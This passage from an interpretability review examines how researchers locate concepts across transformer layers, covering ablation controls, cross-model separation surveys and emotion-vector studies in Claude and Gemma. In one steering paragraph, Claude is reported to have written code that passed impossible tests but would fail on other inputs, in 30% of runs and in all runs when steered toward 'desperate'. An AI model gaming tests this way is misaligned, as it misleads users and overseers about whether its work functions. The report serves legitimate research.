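Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, and random directions show how much of the effect comes from size alone. In the hierarchy study, edits at all layers succeeded 56% of the time with the concept vectors and 0.14% of the time with random vectors of equal length, which is strong evidence that the direction matters.

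The same kind of control undermined a result in Chameleon-7B. Zhang and colleagues ablated the direction at layer 5 and then added it back at layer 6. In this run, ablation lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 13.2 points, about half the drop in the original layer scan, and adding the direction back recovered 8.0 of those points. However, 22 random directions of equal length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery is weak evidence that the model needs this particular direction. Doubling the strength of the added vector reduced accuracy to zero.

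The size of the change made by ablation depends on how much of the activation lies along the ablated direction, so matching random directions to the real one in length is not enough. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096, or 0.024%, of the activations' squared length. Chameleon's direction at layer 5 carries 0.14% after subtracting the mean activation, so ablating it makes a larger change. Zhang and colleagues therefore scaled up the random ablations until they removed as much as the real one. At layers 0 to 7, the real direction had a selectivity of +15.2 points. The 20 random directions averaged −1.9, and none reached +15.2.

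They did not run this stricter control on BAGEL, where it would have been more important. Between 47% and 58% of the activations' squared length lies along the generation direction at layers 21 to 26, but after subtracting the mean only 0.4% to 3.2% remains. Most of what ablation removes is therefore a constant that all texts share, and its loss could disrupt the model in many ways. The same ablation lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. Mean ablation avoids this by removing only the deviation from the mean activation $m$:

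$$h \leftarrow h-\big((h-m)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Random directions are a fairly weak control because the model may dampen them more than concept directions, as happened in *From Stories to Features*. Directions for unrelated concepts, which Nayeem and Rafiei included, are a stricter control.

### Errors in the intervention itself

An ablation can also remove something other than what the researcher intended. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for removing attention heads from GPT-2 small. In this model, a matrix mixes the outputs of all heads before they enter the residual stream. The code set a slice of the vector to zero after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. The correct method zeroes the head's output before the mixing.

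Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two methods' results correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Noise cannot explain the disagreement, because the correct method ranked the heads almost identically on two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

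The faulty code ran normally and produced a plausible ranking, so nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake. Huang therefore added automatic tests to check that the ablation zeroes exactly the right entries and that switching it off restores the original output. Similar tests for interventions on concept directions can check that complete ablation removes the activation's component along the direction and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged.

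A poor choice of outcome measure can hide an effect even if the code is correct. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying questions right, with an average log-probability of −0.83 for the correct word, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, equivalent to a fall from 44% to 29%. At 29%, the correct word may still be the most likely one, so accuracy might not change. On simple addition, the model got every answer wrong even before any intervention, so accuracy could not fall.

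The copying task also shows how hard it is to establish that an effect is specific to one task. The five heads had a far larger effect on unseen copying questions than random sets of heads. But they also affected addition, and their extra effect on copying, compared with addition, was not significantly greater than that of random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker in a larger run with 500 questions (p = 0.274). The heads may therefore matter for many tasks besides copying.

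### Models with a known answer

None of these studies can show which layer is correct, because nobody knows how the models compute the concepts. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose workings they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which layer computes each variable. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow a prescribed internal structure, which gives more realistic weights than Tracr does.

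Neither paper tests mean-difference curves. The first used compiled models to study how variables share dimensions, and the second compared methods for finding the components responsible for a task. One could test the curves by taking a variable that the model computes at, say, layer 3, building a contrast set for it, and checking whether the raw norm, the separation and the ablation effect each point to that layer.

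Compiled models alone would make this test too easy. *Tracr* gives each variable its own dimensions and uses no normalisation, so the raw norm for a well-matched contrast set would jump at layer 3 and stay level, with no misleading peak, if nothing later overwrote the variable. To find out which scores still work under realistic conditions, researchers would have to add, one at a time, complications of trained models such as norm growth, a dominant dimension, and a later layer that turns the variable into a next-token prediction.

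## Separation curves compared across many models

Even when nobody knows the right layer, researchers can check whether separation curves have the same shape in many models. Henry's survey does this for 35 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from eight families including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen. It covers seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the contrast pairs, and the worked examples use 250 pairs per concept. Henry computed the separation at each layer, using the last token of each text.

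A survey like this can find regularities in the shape of the curves, such as how many peaks they have and whether concepts peak in the same order in different models. It can't show where the models compute the concepts, because the same bias can affect every model. For example, the later layers' closeness to the output can produce a late peak in all 35 models, which would then look like a general law.

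Henry published the survey in May 2026 and withdrew several of its claims in an August revision. The two versions show how much such findings depend on the data and definitions.

### Finding and scoring the peaks

The detector looks for local maxima in the separation curve and puts a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. The resulting regions, which Henry calls concept allocation zones, cover the whole depth of the model, so every layer belongs to one of them. A peak's prominence is its height above the higher of the two low points on either side. The detector ignores peaks whose prominence is below 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and it merges regions if the valley between them is very shallow. Each region then gets a score:

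$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{L}}$$

$\bar S$ is the average separation over all $L$ layers. $C$, which Henry calls coherence, is the share of variance in the two groups' pooled activations that lies along the direction of greatest variance. $\bar C$ is the average of $C$ over layers.

Suppose the separation in a 24-layer model climbs to 0.8, dips to 0.6 at layer 12, rises to 1.0 and ends at 0.7. The early peak has a prominence of 0.2 and the late one 0.3. If the average separation is 0.6, coherence is average at both peaks, and each region covers half the layers, the regions score 0.47 and 0.71. Henry calls regions that score above 0.5 "major" and those that score below 0.05 "gentle". The late peak's prominence comes from the fall at the end of the model, and if the curve had stayed at 1.0,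 it would have had no late peak.

Coherence is a questionable part of the score because, as Henry acknowledges, a dominant dimension unrelated to the concept raises it. Such a dimension can also distort the separation curve. The 0.5% threshold is very low. On a curve with a maximum of 1.17, a bump of 0.006 counts as a peak. Henry's companion study compared the gentle regions with what shuffled data would produce, but only in 5 of 28 models.

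### Several peaks per concept

Henry found an average of 2.20 regions per concept and model. In May, the average was 3.4 on an earlier version of the dataset. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a companion paper by Henry, applies the same method to 17 concepts in 29 base models (models without instruction training). Of the 493 concept-model pairs, 113 had one region, 225 had two and 155 had three or more. Reporting only the best layer would omit at least one other peak in about three quarters of these pairs.

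The mean-difference vectors at a concept's early and late peaks are very different. Across 34 concept-model combinations with several peaks, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Sampling noise cannot explain this in most models. When *Geometric Evolution Maps* computed a peak-layer vector from each half of the pairs, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 in seven models. Gemma-2-2B was an exception at 0.76, and the paper estimates that equally stable vectors would require about 15 times as many pairs for it as for GPT-2.

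In May, Henry concluded that the model has two distinct representations of the concept, with an abrupt transition at the valley between the peaks. The August version withdraws the claim of an abrupt transition because, in a further check, vectors turned no more sharply at valleys than a shuffled baseline would predict. It also leaves open whether there are two representations or one direction that turns gradually.

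Gradual turning could produce such low similarities. In the study of mathematical concepts, even random pseudo-concepts had a cosine similarity of about 0.89 between adjacent layers. If every layer turns the vector in a new, unrelated direction, these similarities multiply to 0.39 after 8 layers and 0.12 after 18, nearly the range Henry found. For peaks that far apart, researchers would therefore need to compare the similarity with that of pseudo-concepts before attributing its low value to the concept.

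### The order of concepts

The survey also tested whether concepts peak in the same order in different models. Henry measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of concept pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order. In May, the median $\tau$ between a model's ranking and the consensus was 0.473, and $\tau$ was positive in all 26 base models. The August recalculation gave a median of 0.05, with positive values in 17 of 29 models, about what chance would produce. With another definition of a concept's dominant peak, the median rose to 0.43.

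Seven concepts form 21 pairs. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.05 means that 11 pairs are in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, while 0.43 means 15 and 6. Whether the models share an order therefore depends on how the researcher chooses between several peaks on the same curve. In GPT-2 XL, for example, negation has a peak of 0.44 at layer 13 and another of 0.41 at layer 19, so a small change in the data could move negation's location by six layers.

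Changing the texts also moves the peaks. For four models, Henry's companion study replaced Claude's pairs with about 1,400 pairs per concept from 14 different models. Broad categories of concepts kept their order, but the peaks for individual concepts moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, or four to five layers in a 48-layer model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that the same study found a median $\tau$ of 0.404 for 17 concepts. Concepts may therefore follow a loose common order, but the depth of any one concept is much less certain.

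Some of the contrast sets had more basic problems that good separation can't reveal. When people rated ten of the pairs for moral valence, none passed, because the texts meant to lack moral content described morally bad behaviour instead. The resulting vector contrasts good with bad, not moral with neutral. In the pairs for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, about 72% of the labels were originally reversed. If the differences within correctly and wrongly labelled pairs are otherwise alike, the mean-difference vector keeps 44% of its length and points the opposite way. The separation curve would be lower but could still have a convincing peak.

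### Seven predictions

Henry posted seven predictions on a website in April 2026, before running the full analysis. The website is not an external registry. Henry had also already seen in early data that some curves have several peaks, and this influenced the design of the detector.

| Prediction | Verdict in May | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of a region is the best place to intervene | Not supported | Not supported |
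| Concepts have a consistent order across models | Partially supported | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider regions | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Separation falls more after a region if the concept's words have similar unembedding rows | Not testable | Not testable |
| Concept vectors from different models match best at similar depths | Supported | Deferred |
| Early peaks reflect single words and late peaks reflect combinations of words | Not supported | Not supported |
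| The number of peaks depends more on architecture than on size | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Henry no longer fully supports any of the predictions. In the companion study, which covers more concepts, he rates the first three as partially supported. The result on abstract concepts is based on only six concepts, which Henry ranked by abstractness without an outside scale. The prediction about unembedding rows assumed that each curve peaks once and then declines, but most curves don't. For the prediction about words, Henry compared the vectors at both peaks with the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" for credibility, and found cosine similarities of about 0.02.

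In May, vectors from different models matched better at similar depths than at different ones in all 563 valid comparisons. This made the deferred prediction look like the survey's strongest result, but the prediction was about peaks, and the comparisons used fixed depths of 30%, 50% and 70%. They may show that models process text in similar stages, but they don't show that the peaks mark those stages.

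### Depth and the best place to intervene

Henry predicted that removing a concept's direction in the middle of a region would suppress the concept most for the least damage to unrelated text. This is the failed prediction that matters most for locating concepts. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removing the direction at any later layer worked about as well, and the damage was smallest near the end, so the best place was after the region. If the direction stays in the residual stream, this result would be the same wherever the model had formed the concept. The layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models.

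*Geometric Evolution Maps* tested the related idea that vectors are better just after a region, once their direction has settled, than at its peak. For each concept, it removed the vectors at all of the concept's peaks in one run and at the layers just after its regions in another, then measured how much separation remained at the final layer. Removing vectors at the later layers left less separation in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%).

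This comparison favours the later layers, because fewer layers remain to restore what the ablation removed. A concept's last region also always ends at the model's final layer, so one of the later ablations always took place at or next to the layer where the study measured the outcome.

In the May version, the layers after the regions did better than a control layer of similar depth in 88% of cases, by an average of 32.5 percentage points. However, the control removed a vector at only one layer, matched in depth to the earliest ablated layer, while the main condition removed vectors at about 2.6 layers on average. In August, Henry gave every ablated layer its own control at a similar depth, and the advantage nearly vanished. The layers after the regions did better in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is statistically indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.46).

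The 69.2% and 53.3% figures come from different comparisons, so their difference does not measure how much of the gain is due to depth. But if other layers at the same depth work about as well, depth probably explains most of the gain. In GPT-2 XL, an extreme case, the later layers beat the peaks for all 17 concepts but beat the depth-matched controls for only 5.

The new control also has a weakness, because no layers remain after a concept's last region. In 453 cases, at least one control layer therefore had to come from inside a region. In the other 40, the layers after the regions did better than the control layers only 16 times, so there is no sign that this problem hid an advantage for the layers after the regions.

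An apparent difference between architectures was also no longer significant with more data. In May, 11 of 13 models with standard attention did better with the later layers, compared with 2 of 7 models with grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory (p = 0.022). In August the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9 (p = 0.46). The change came partly from the added models and partly from three of the original models, which gave the opposite result when Henry measured them again.

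### A test on behaviour

The best evidence that peaks matter comes from removing a concept's direction at single layers. At gentle peaks, this reduced the final separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98% of cases, compared with 28% at layers far from any peak. The contrast is larger for bigger reductions. Removal at a peak is about 1.7 times as likely as removal at a distant layer to reduce separation by at least 5 points, and about 20 times as likely to reduce it by at least 50.

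Henry points out that this test is partly circular. Separation measures the distance between the group means, and ablation removes that difference, so the separation at the ablated layer falls to zero by definition. Only the effect that reaches the final layer is informative. The test also compares layers chosen for high separation with layers chosen for low separation, which favours the peaks. Higher scores also don't mean larger effects, since some high-scoring early regions had almost no effect, while lower-scoring deep regions reduced separation by about 30%.

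Measuring behaviour avoids this circularity. In a pilot with 28 base models, reported in a companion study, Henry removed concept directions at a single layer and examined the models' next-token predictions. In 27 models the effect was specific to the concept's direction, so the models do respond to these vectors. But removing them at the peak suppressed the concept no better than removing them at matched control layers. A larger experiment might still find a modest advantage for the peaks, but so far the only evidence that they are special comes from tests that measure separation.

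### A peak at layer 45 of 48

The survey's worked example is credibility in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47. In May the separation peaked at layer 29, with a value of 1.05. After Henry rebuilt the dataset to a true 250 pairs per concept, it peaked at layer 45, with a value of 1.17 and a region score of 0.84. Treating the peak as the concept's location would therefore move credibility from 60% to 94% of the model's depth.

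The new score implies that separation drops steeply after the peak at layer 45. Only layers 46 and 47 remain, and the prominence cannot exceed the fall across them. If coherence at the peak is average, even a region as wide as the whole model needs a prominence of 0.42 times the average separation to score 0.84. So the separation probably falls by at least that much in two layers. The last layers may be moving the group means together, or they may be increasing the spread within each group as the stream comes to represent a different next word for each passage. Either way, the peak is at layer 45 partly because the last two layers reduce the separation.

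Uniform growth of the residual stream cannot explain the peak, because separation already corrects for it, but several other explanations remain:

| Possible cause of the peak | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out credibility late | Each layer's own contribution to the difference, compared with shuffled labels | Unusually large contributions just before layer 45, and little separation earlier at any token |
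| Attention copies the information late | Separation at earlier tokens in the passage | High separation there long before layer 45 |
| The two groups have different next words | Separation after removing the directions that most affect those words' scores | The late peak disappears and the one near layer 29 remains |
| The spread in irrelevant dimensions shrinks | Raw norm and spread plotted separately, and $d'$ along the mean-difference line | A dip in the spread at layer 45 with no rise in $d'$ |
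| The choice of pairs decides between two similar peaks | The whole curve recomputed on many random resamples of the pairs | The highest peak alternates between the two depths |
| The passages also differ in style or length | New pairs from other writers, matched for length | The peak moves or disappears |

Probe accuracy would probably not help locate the concept. At a separation of 1.17, the distance between the group means is greater than the total spread within the groups. If 5% of the within-group variance lies along the line between the means, they are more than five standard deviations apart on that line, and a probe would be right over 99% of the time. Layer 29 would score nearly as high. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, logistic regression probes for 17 concepts in six other models had an average AUROC of 0.998 on unseen pairs, which leaves little room for a peak.

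To find out which layers GPT-2 XL depends on, a researcher could end every passage with the same words, such as "The author of this text is", and compare the probabilities of "reliable" and "unreliable". The researcher could then patch activations from a credible passage into its less credible partner, one layer and token position at a time. If patching the original passage's tokens no longer changes those probabilities after layer 30, the model no longer needs credibility information from those tokens in later layers, even if separation there is high at layer 45.

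These patching experiments require new runs of the model, but the activations Henry has published are enough to resample the pairs and to plot the norm and the spread separately. Resampling is the obvious place to start, since the peak has already moved by 16 layers once.

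## Emotion vectors measured at every layer

Henry's survey compared one score across 35 models. Two other projects ran many tests on one set of vectors, which represent 171 emotions such as "calm" and "desperate". Anthropic built the vectors for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. In September, Adam Hollowell of the University of North Carolina repeated the procedure on the open model Gemma 2 27B. Depending on the test, the results point to the first layer, the middle, the last layer or no layer in particular.

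### How Anthropic built the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in total across all emotions. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so a story had to convey nervousness through details such as sweaty palms or a cracking voice. All emotions shared the same topics, which keeps a subject such as eviction from dominating the vector for "desperate".

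At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens of a story from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. Starting there also leaves out the first token, whose huge activation can distort an average. They then averaged over all stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction. It also makes each vector relative to the whole set, so a high score for "sad" means that a text resembles the sad stories more than it resembles the average emotional story.

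Some confounds survive this step because they differ between the groups of stories. To remove them, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to explain half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector:

$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - PP^\top v_e$$

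where the columns of $P$ are the components. If neutral dialogues vary strongly along a direction for formatting, for example, the cleaned vectors have nothing along that direction. The cleanup can't remove a confound that neutral dialogues lack, such as the racing hearts of frightened characters. The main findings were the same with and without it.

For steering, they expressed the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm at the same layer, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector whose length is 5% of that average. They also tested whether the vectors respond to meaning or only to particular words, using prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in high doses. The emotion scores changed with the dose.

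### From the present words to the coming reply

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional tone of the current words, while later layers take in the context and represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming tokens. They base this conclusion mainly on four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| A marriage has been "good" or "hard" lately, followed by identical sentences about a party | "Happy" scores differ at "good" or "hard" but barely during the party sentences | The difference continues through the party sentences and is large just before the reply |
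| A user feels great after 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol | No clear difference at the number | "Terrified" scores are higher for 8,000 mg, especially just before the reply |
| A user does or does not feel an emotion | Similar scores at the emotion word | The score falls to near zero if the user does not feel it |
| Two people feel different emotions, and the text later refers back to each | Low scores at the later reference | The score for that person's emotion rises |

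Part of this pattern was bound to occur, because the party sentences consist of the same tokens in both versions. Their token vectors are identical, so only attention can bring in a difference, and any information from earlier in a text would be weak or absent in the early layers and appear later. The negation result is more informative, because the score for the negated emotion falls, whereas growth of the residual stream would enlarge the scores for both versions.

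The evidence about upcoming tokens comes mostly from eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Emotion scores at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, while scores at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59. This compares two token positions at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so it doesn't show that scores at later layers match the reply better than scores at early ones.

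The scores just before the reply may also partly reflect the model's prediction of the reply's first words. Claude's answer about the cryptocurrency began "I'm concerned", and a vocabulary readout of the vectors ranks such words highly. For example, the top tokens for "desperate" include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". Banning emotion words from the stories doesn't rule this out, because a model can assign a high probability to a word that doesn't appear in the text.

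Steering shows that the vectors do more than promote emotion words. In one programming task, the tests required code that could sum a list impossibly fast. Without steering, Claude cheated in 30% of runs by writing code that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and the example transcript contains no visible sign of desperation.

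### Readable at every layer, effective in the middle

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors influence Claude's preferences or only correlate with them. They had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and converted its choices into ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the activities' scores on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with their scores on the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that describe an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

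They then repeated both measurements for these two vectors across layers. The correlations hardly changed with depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention in the middle layers reads the emotion from the activity's tokens, which would explain why changing those tokens in later layers has little effect. Similarly, in the steering experiments on "Paris", edits stopped working once the information had probably moved elsewhere.

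The correlation may be flat across layers because words such as "defraud" and "trusted" already differ in how pleasant they are. A score that reflected little more than the words in each description could therefore track the ratings at every layer. The most positive emotions also tended to have the highest correlations with the ratings (r = 0.76 across emotions). The experiments on Gemma directly tested how much emotional structure comes from words alone.

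### The same vectors in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, kept every setting that Anthropic had disclosed and changed only the model, using the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had the same version of Claude write 205,200 new ones, along with 500 neutral dialogues. Gemma has 46 layers, numbered 0 to 45, and Hollowell chose layer 31 in advance to match Anthropic's two-thirds depth.

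The mean activation norm grows by about 9% per layer on average, from about 940 at layer 0 to 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. The emotion vectors also get longer, and their average length peaks at the last layer, so locating emotion by their raw norm would point to layer 45.

Hollowell's main measurements do not depend on the length of the vectors. At each layer, he computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors and compared the results with those at layer 31. He also compared each emotion's ten nearest neighbours with those at layer 31. Finally, he took the principal components of the 171 vectors and, for the 45 emotions with human ratings, correlated the first component with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second with arousal (how intense it is).

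| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Neighbours shared with layer 31, out of 10 | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

At layer 31, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, close to Claude's 0.81 and 0.66. With only 45 rated emotions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

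The arrangement of the emotions changes most at layers 22 to 26 and then stays almost constant through layer 40. Using layer 31 as the reference raises the similarity scores of nearby layers, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because similarity to layer 31 is much higher nine layers after it than ten layers before it. The largest change between adjacent layers in this stretch is also from layer 21 to layer 22. "Consolidation" is a fair word for this change because the arrangement at the first layers is already fairly similar to the one at layer 31. Hollowell found no reason to prefer any one layer within layers 27 to 34.

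### What the token embeddings already contain

To find out how much of this structure exists before any layer runs, Hollowell built a second set of vectors from the token embeddings alone. He looked up the tokens of the same stories in the model's embedding table, averaged their vectors from the 50th token onward, and applied the same subtraction and the same kind of cleanup. Before the cleanup, the result is

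$$v_e = \sum_t \left(f_e(t)-\bar f(t)\right)E_t$$

where $E_t$ is the fixed vector of token $t$, $f_e(t)$ is its average share of the tokens in stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar f(t)$ is the mean of that share over all emotions. If "trembling" makes up 0.20% of the tokens in frightened stories and 0.05% on average, it contributes 0.0015 times its vector. Rearranging the words of a story would change nothing, and a "not" has no effect on the word after it.

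The baseline contains only the choice of words and what the embedding table encodes about each one, so it separates structure inherited from the table from structure the layers compute. Anything that depends on how the words combine must come from the layers. The baseline and the layer 31 measurements used the same stories, so the stories can't explain a difference between the two.

| Measurement | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
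|---|---|---|
| Valence correlation | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal correlation | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The similarity of 0.882 almost equals the 0.887 for layers 0 to 11. A researcher who found a neat arrangement of these emotions at layer 5 would have no reason to attribute it to layer 5, because the words of the stories already produce nearly the same arrangement.

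The two valence correlations don't show how much of valence is inherited and how much is computed. The layers might strengthen the direction already in the table, or build a different one that also tracks the ratings. Measuring the angle between the two directions would help decide which, and Hollowell has released the vectors needed to do it.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the baseline in October on six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The valence correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51, and none of the arousal correlations differed significantly from zero. Without the cleanup, the valence correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 in the four smaller models and to 0.38 in the two larger ones. In the smaller models, something other than emotion evidently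 dominated the first component of the uncleaned vectors.

In the September study, Hollowell concluded that the network has to build arousal itself. The rise in correlation from 0.18 to 0.67 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it uses only the second principal component. At layer 26, that component alone had an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the second and third combined reached 0.71. At layer 31, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.75. So most of the apparent rise between these two layers came from arousal moving onto the second component. Applying the two-component measure to the token embeddings would show how much of the remaining gap has the same cause.

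Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because it appeared on the second component only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. The October study found similar sensitivity to layer in the 2B base model, where the arousal correlation rose from 0.50 at layer 17 to 0.66 at layer 18.

### When the vectors become readable as words

Hollowell also used a vocabulary readout to find the layer where each vector begins to favour its emotion's name. He ranked the name among all 256,000 tokens and called the vectors readable once the median rank fell below 10,000. The median was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22, then dropped to 5,400 at layer 23. Common words became readable no earlier than rare ones.

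This jump falls within the layers where the geometry consolidates, but the October study weakens the case that one change produces both. In both 27B models, the names entered the top 1,000 only at layer 29 and the top 100 at layer 34, so the match depends on the cut-off of 10,000. In the 2B and 9B models, the median name was readable from layer 0, although the geometry consolidated at layers 7 to 10. Neither event therefore happens at half depth in every model, even within one family. Size alone may not explain the difference, because Google trained the 27B models from scratch and the smaller ones to imitate a larger model.

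The measurements also lack a control for other words. If vectors for colours or animals become readable at layer 23 too, the jump reflects a general change in how the 27B models prepare their output.

Applying Gemma's final normalisation to a difference vector before reading it out as tokens can distort the result. The largest learned weight in that normalisation is about 82. Hollowell argues that the ordinary variation in a full activation limits the effect of such weights, and that a difference vector lacks this variation. In a two-dimensional example with weights of 82 and 1, the difference vector (0.1, 1) becomes (8.2, 1), so the smaller component ends up larger than the other. When Hollowell applied the normalisation to the vectors at layer 31, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for "guilty", and the lists for "afraid" and "surprised" began with meaningless fragments.

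Hollowell therefore used the plain unembedding for the word lists but kept the normalisation when looking for the first readable layer, since the model applies it before computing token scores. Both choices are defensible, because the plain version measures which tokens a vector points towards, while the normalisation weights affect how much an added vector would change the model's actual scores. But the layer 23 result therefore comes from the version that gave worse word lists at layer 31. Some software also merges the weights into the unembedding when it loads a model, so a researcher can apply them without noticing.

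### Where the vectors peak within a text

The token where an emotion vector scores highest can be misleading, just as the layer where it scores highest can. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents and found the highest-scoring token for each emotion vector at layer 31. For 90 of the 171 vectors, or 52.6%, that token was a numeral, punctuation, white space or a function word such as "the". The share of irrelevant tokens could be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other tokens were relevant. Even when one of the top documents contained the emotion's name, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

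The most common type of peak was a numeral, because one source replaces people's names with labels such as "NAME_1", and the scores peaked on the digit in sentences about how that person felt. The digit has nothing to do with emotion, but attention may have gathered information about the person there, or the peak may be an accident of the unusual label. Random directions peaked on non-conceptual tokens even more often, 66% of the time, so much of the problem comes from looking at extreme scores.

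The vectors did detect emotional passages. For every emotion, the average score was at least one standard deviation higher on the stories than on ordinary text, and the median difference was 2.1 standard deviations. The vectors were less good at telling similar emotions apart. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear-related vectors had 320 places in total but contained only 72 different peaks. Hollowell compares the whole group to a detector of racing hearts.

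Checking ordinary text also helped Sofroniew and colleagues reject a probe that had looked good. They trained it to detect emotions that a speaker feels but may not express. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of unseen test cases, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

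### The decline in the last layers

From layer 41 onward in Gemma 2 27B, the arrangement of the emotions becomes less similar to their arrangement at layer 31. The activation norm also falls from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43, its only large drop. In September, Hollowell attributed both changes to Gemma's final normalisation. That explanation is doubtful, because the final normalisation comes after layer 45 and can't reduce the norm at layer 43. The norm can fall there only if layer 43 adds an output that points partly against the residual stream.

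The October study found a marked decline only in the 27B base model, so the decline is not a general feature of late layers. Hollowell compared the tables of similarities between emotions at seven layers from the middle of each model to its end. The tables' average agreement was 0.949 in the 27B base model and 0.992 to 0.993 in the other five models. Leaving out layer 45 raised the base model's figure to 0.994. The decline appeared again in two further extractions of the activations, so it is not an accident of one run. It builds up gradually and is steepest between layers 43 and 44, one layer after the drop in the norm. It is much milder in the instruction-tuned 27B model.

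Being close to the output can't by itself explain this, since all six models have to produce a next token. Hollowell leaves the cause open. Layer 45 had also made instruction tuning appear to raise the stability of the later layers and larger model size appear to lower it. Both effects vanished or reversed without that layer. Hollowell therefore recommends repeating any comparison of layer ranges with one layer left out at a time.

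### Interventions still missing in Gemma

Both projects found that a wide range of layers, including those around two-thirds depth, represents emotions in a similar arrangement. Neither identified a layer that produces this arrangement, and only the Claude study tested whether a model uses it. Hollowell did no steering or ablation in either Gemma study, so we don't know whether the consolidation at layers 22 to 26 affects what Gemma writes. The preference results from Claude can't answer this question, because Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Claude and Gemma's base version is not an assistant.

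In the September paper, Hollowell proposes adding the layer-31 vectors before, at and after layers 22 to 26. If adding them at layer 15 changed Gemma's writing as effectively as adding them later, the model would be able to use them without the consolidation happening first. He also suggests altering the valence direction of the embedding table to see whether the later valence structure depends on it.

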